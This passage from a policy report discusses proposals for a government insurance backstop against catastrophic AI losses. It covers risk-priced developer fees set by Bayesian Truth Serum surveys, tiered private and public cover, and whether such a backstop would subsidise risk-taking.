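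These boundaries are much less certain than those for insurers, because nobody has data on a modern economy that has lost a fifth of its output for a year through a worldwide disaster. An AI disaster could also stop governments from sending aid. In 2020 the US government paid most households electronically. After an attack on the payments system, it might be able to borrow enough to help everyone but have no quick way to send the money.

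### Proposals for an AI backstop

Several proposals would settle in advance how much the government would pay, and most would also charge AI developers for part of the cost.

#### An indemnity with a price that depends on risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government programme that any company would have to join if it trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The government would promise to pay for disasters, and for each training run the developer would pay a fee based on the estimated risk. A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), argues that the developer alone should be liable for such disasters, up to a limit and without proof of negligence, and should have to buy insurance for that liability.

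The nuclear programme once charged operators for a federal indemnity too, but the fee was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number. As Trout notes, an operator could not lower the fee by running its plant more safely.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including those at the AI companies, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would give an answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

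Suppose experts are asked whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. They predict that 20% will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes scores ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.69 points, and each no scores ln(0.60 / 0.80) = -0.29. The method works because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than other people do. So if they expect most others to answer honestly, their own honest answer is, as far as they can tell, the most likely to be more common than predicted.

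Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. Developers could still agree to give low estimates, so he also proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. The government would add nothing to a project that received $4 million from one developer, but if four developers gave $1 million each, it would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

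The weak point is the probability estimate, because people can answer a survey truthfully and still be wrong when nobody has much evidence. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the fee would be $100 million at a 0.01% chance and $10 billion at 1%. Estimates of the chance of the worst AI disasters differ at least a hundredfold too.

#### Layers of private and public money

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover. Frontier AI developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The proposal draws on federal programmes for nuclear power, terrorism, crops and floods, and on medical malpractice insurance. But a pool that paid for routine losses might have little left when a catastrophe came. The nuclear scheme avoids this by using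 its pool only after private insurance runs out.

Allen, writing for the think tank CSIS, also prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism programme. He cites a rough design by Trout and colleagues that combines about $500 million of private insurance with an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The next table applies this design to AI disasters of different sizes, assuming the pool is $25 billion and the government pays everything above it.

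| Liability from the disaster | Private cover, $ billion | Industry pool, $ billion | Government, $ billion | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| $50 billion | 0.5 | 25 | 24.5 | 49% |
| $500 billion | 0.5 | 25 | 474.5 | 95% |

The developers would pay for moderate disasters themselves, while taxpayers would pay for nearly all of the largest. The US government could easily borrow enough to pay a $475 billion bill.

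Allen wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers had excluded. Without that information, Congress would be guessing how much to promise. The law would also have to define which failures of AI models count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them. A contract that leaves such questions open can lead to a long dispute, like Merck's over whether the NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war.

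Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the government could begin cheaply by asking insurers each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical AI disaster, as it already does for terrorism. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The first estimates might be poor, but hardly any exist now.

Waiting for data also has drawbacks. After September 11, Congress took 14 months to pass the terrorism insurance law, and builders struggled to insure their projects in the meantime. Leung and colleagues think that, of the arrangements they compare, a federal backstop could absorb the largest AI losses but has the poorest political prospects in the near term, because no disaster has yet pushed Congress to act.

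### Whether a backstop would subsidise risk

If the government covers disasters for free, it makes risky activities cheaper. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on a safety measure that cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The measure would reduce the expected loss by $500 million, well over its cost. But if private insurers and the industry pool paid only the first $25.5 billion, their expected saving would be about $128 million, and the developer's would be smaller still. The government would receive most of the benefit, so the developer might not buy the measure.

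A fee that matched the risk would solve this. Spending $200 million on the measure would cut the developer's fee from $1 billion to $500 million, saving it more than twice what it spent.

The terrorism programme partly supports the worry about subsidies. The Treasury estimates that insurers earned about $64 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, excluding captives, and paid nothing for the federal reinsurance behind it. The Treasury certified no attacks in that period, so taxpayers have not yet paid any claims under the programme. Allen reports that Trout and colleagues consider the programme a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

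Captives seem to benefit most. In the data centre exercise, the Treasury would pay 48% of their losses, compared with 26% of large ordinary insurers' losses. The deductible is based on premiums, so it is small for a captive that collects little in premiums and insures very large risks. A captive owned by an AI developer could benefit in the same way.

Congress has made the terrorism programme less generous. The threshold for recovering federal money rose from $29.5 billion in 2015 to $58.7 billion in 2026, partly because premiums grew. The Treasury finds that the programme has kept terrorism insurance available and affordable without discouraging insurers from offering it, but the Treasury runs the programme, so it is not a neutral judge.

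Terrorism is probably too favourable a comparison, though. The owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it, so cheap insurance does not make attacks much more likely. An AI developer decides how to test its models and when to release them, so a free backstop could do more harm in AI than it has done in terrorism insurance. Federal flood insurance may be a better comparison. For decades it charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and it still owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, even after Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

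Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American professors of insurance law, doubt that AI needs special help. Allen reports that they expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated and a market to develop as it did for cyber risk. He replies that if they are right, a government backstop would cost nothing because it would never have to pay. But developers would know about the backstop from the start, and that could make them less careful even in years when the government paid nothing.

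Trout has a stronger answer, which is that developers already have a free backstop. A government cannot convincingly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, so developers can expect some public money after a catastrophe. A formal programme that charged them for the risk would reduce this subsidy, while one that charged nothing would probably increase it.

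No state could compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe, but Trout's fee could still be useful against one because a developer would have to pay more to train a more dangerous model.
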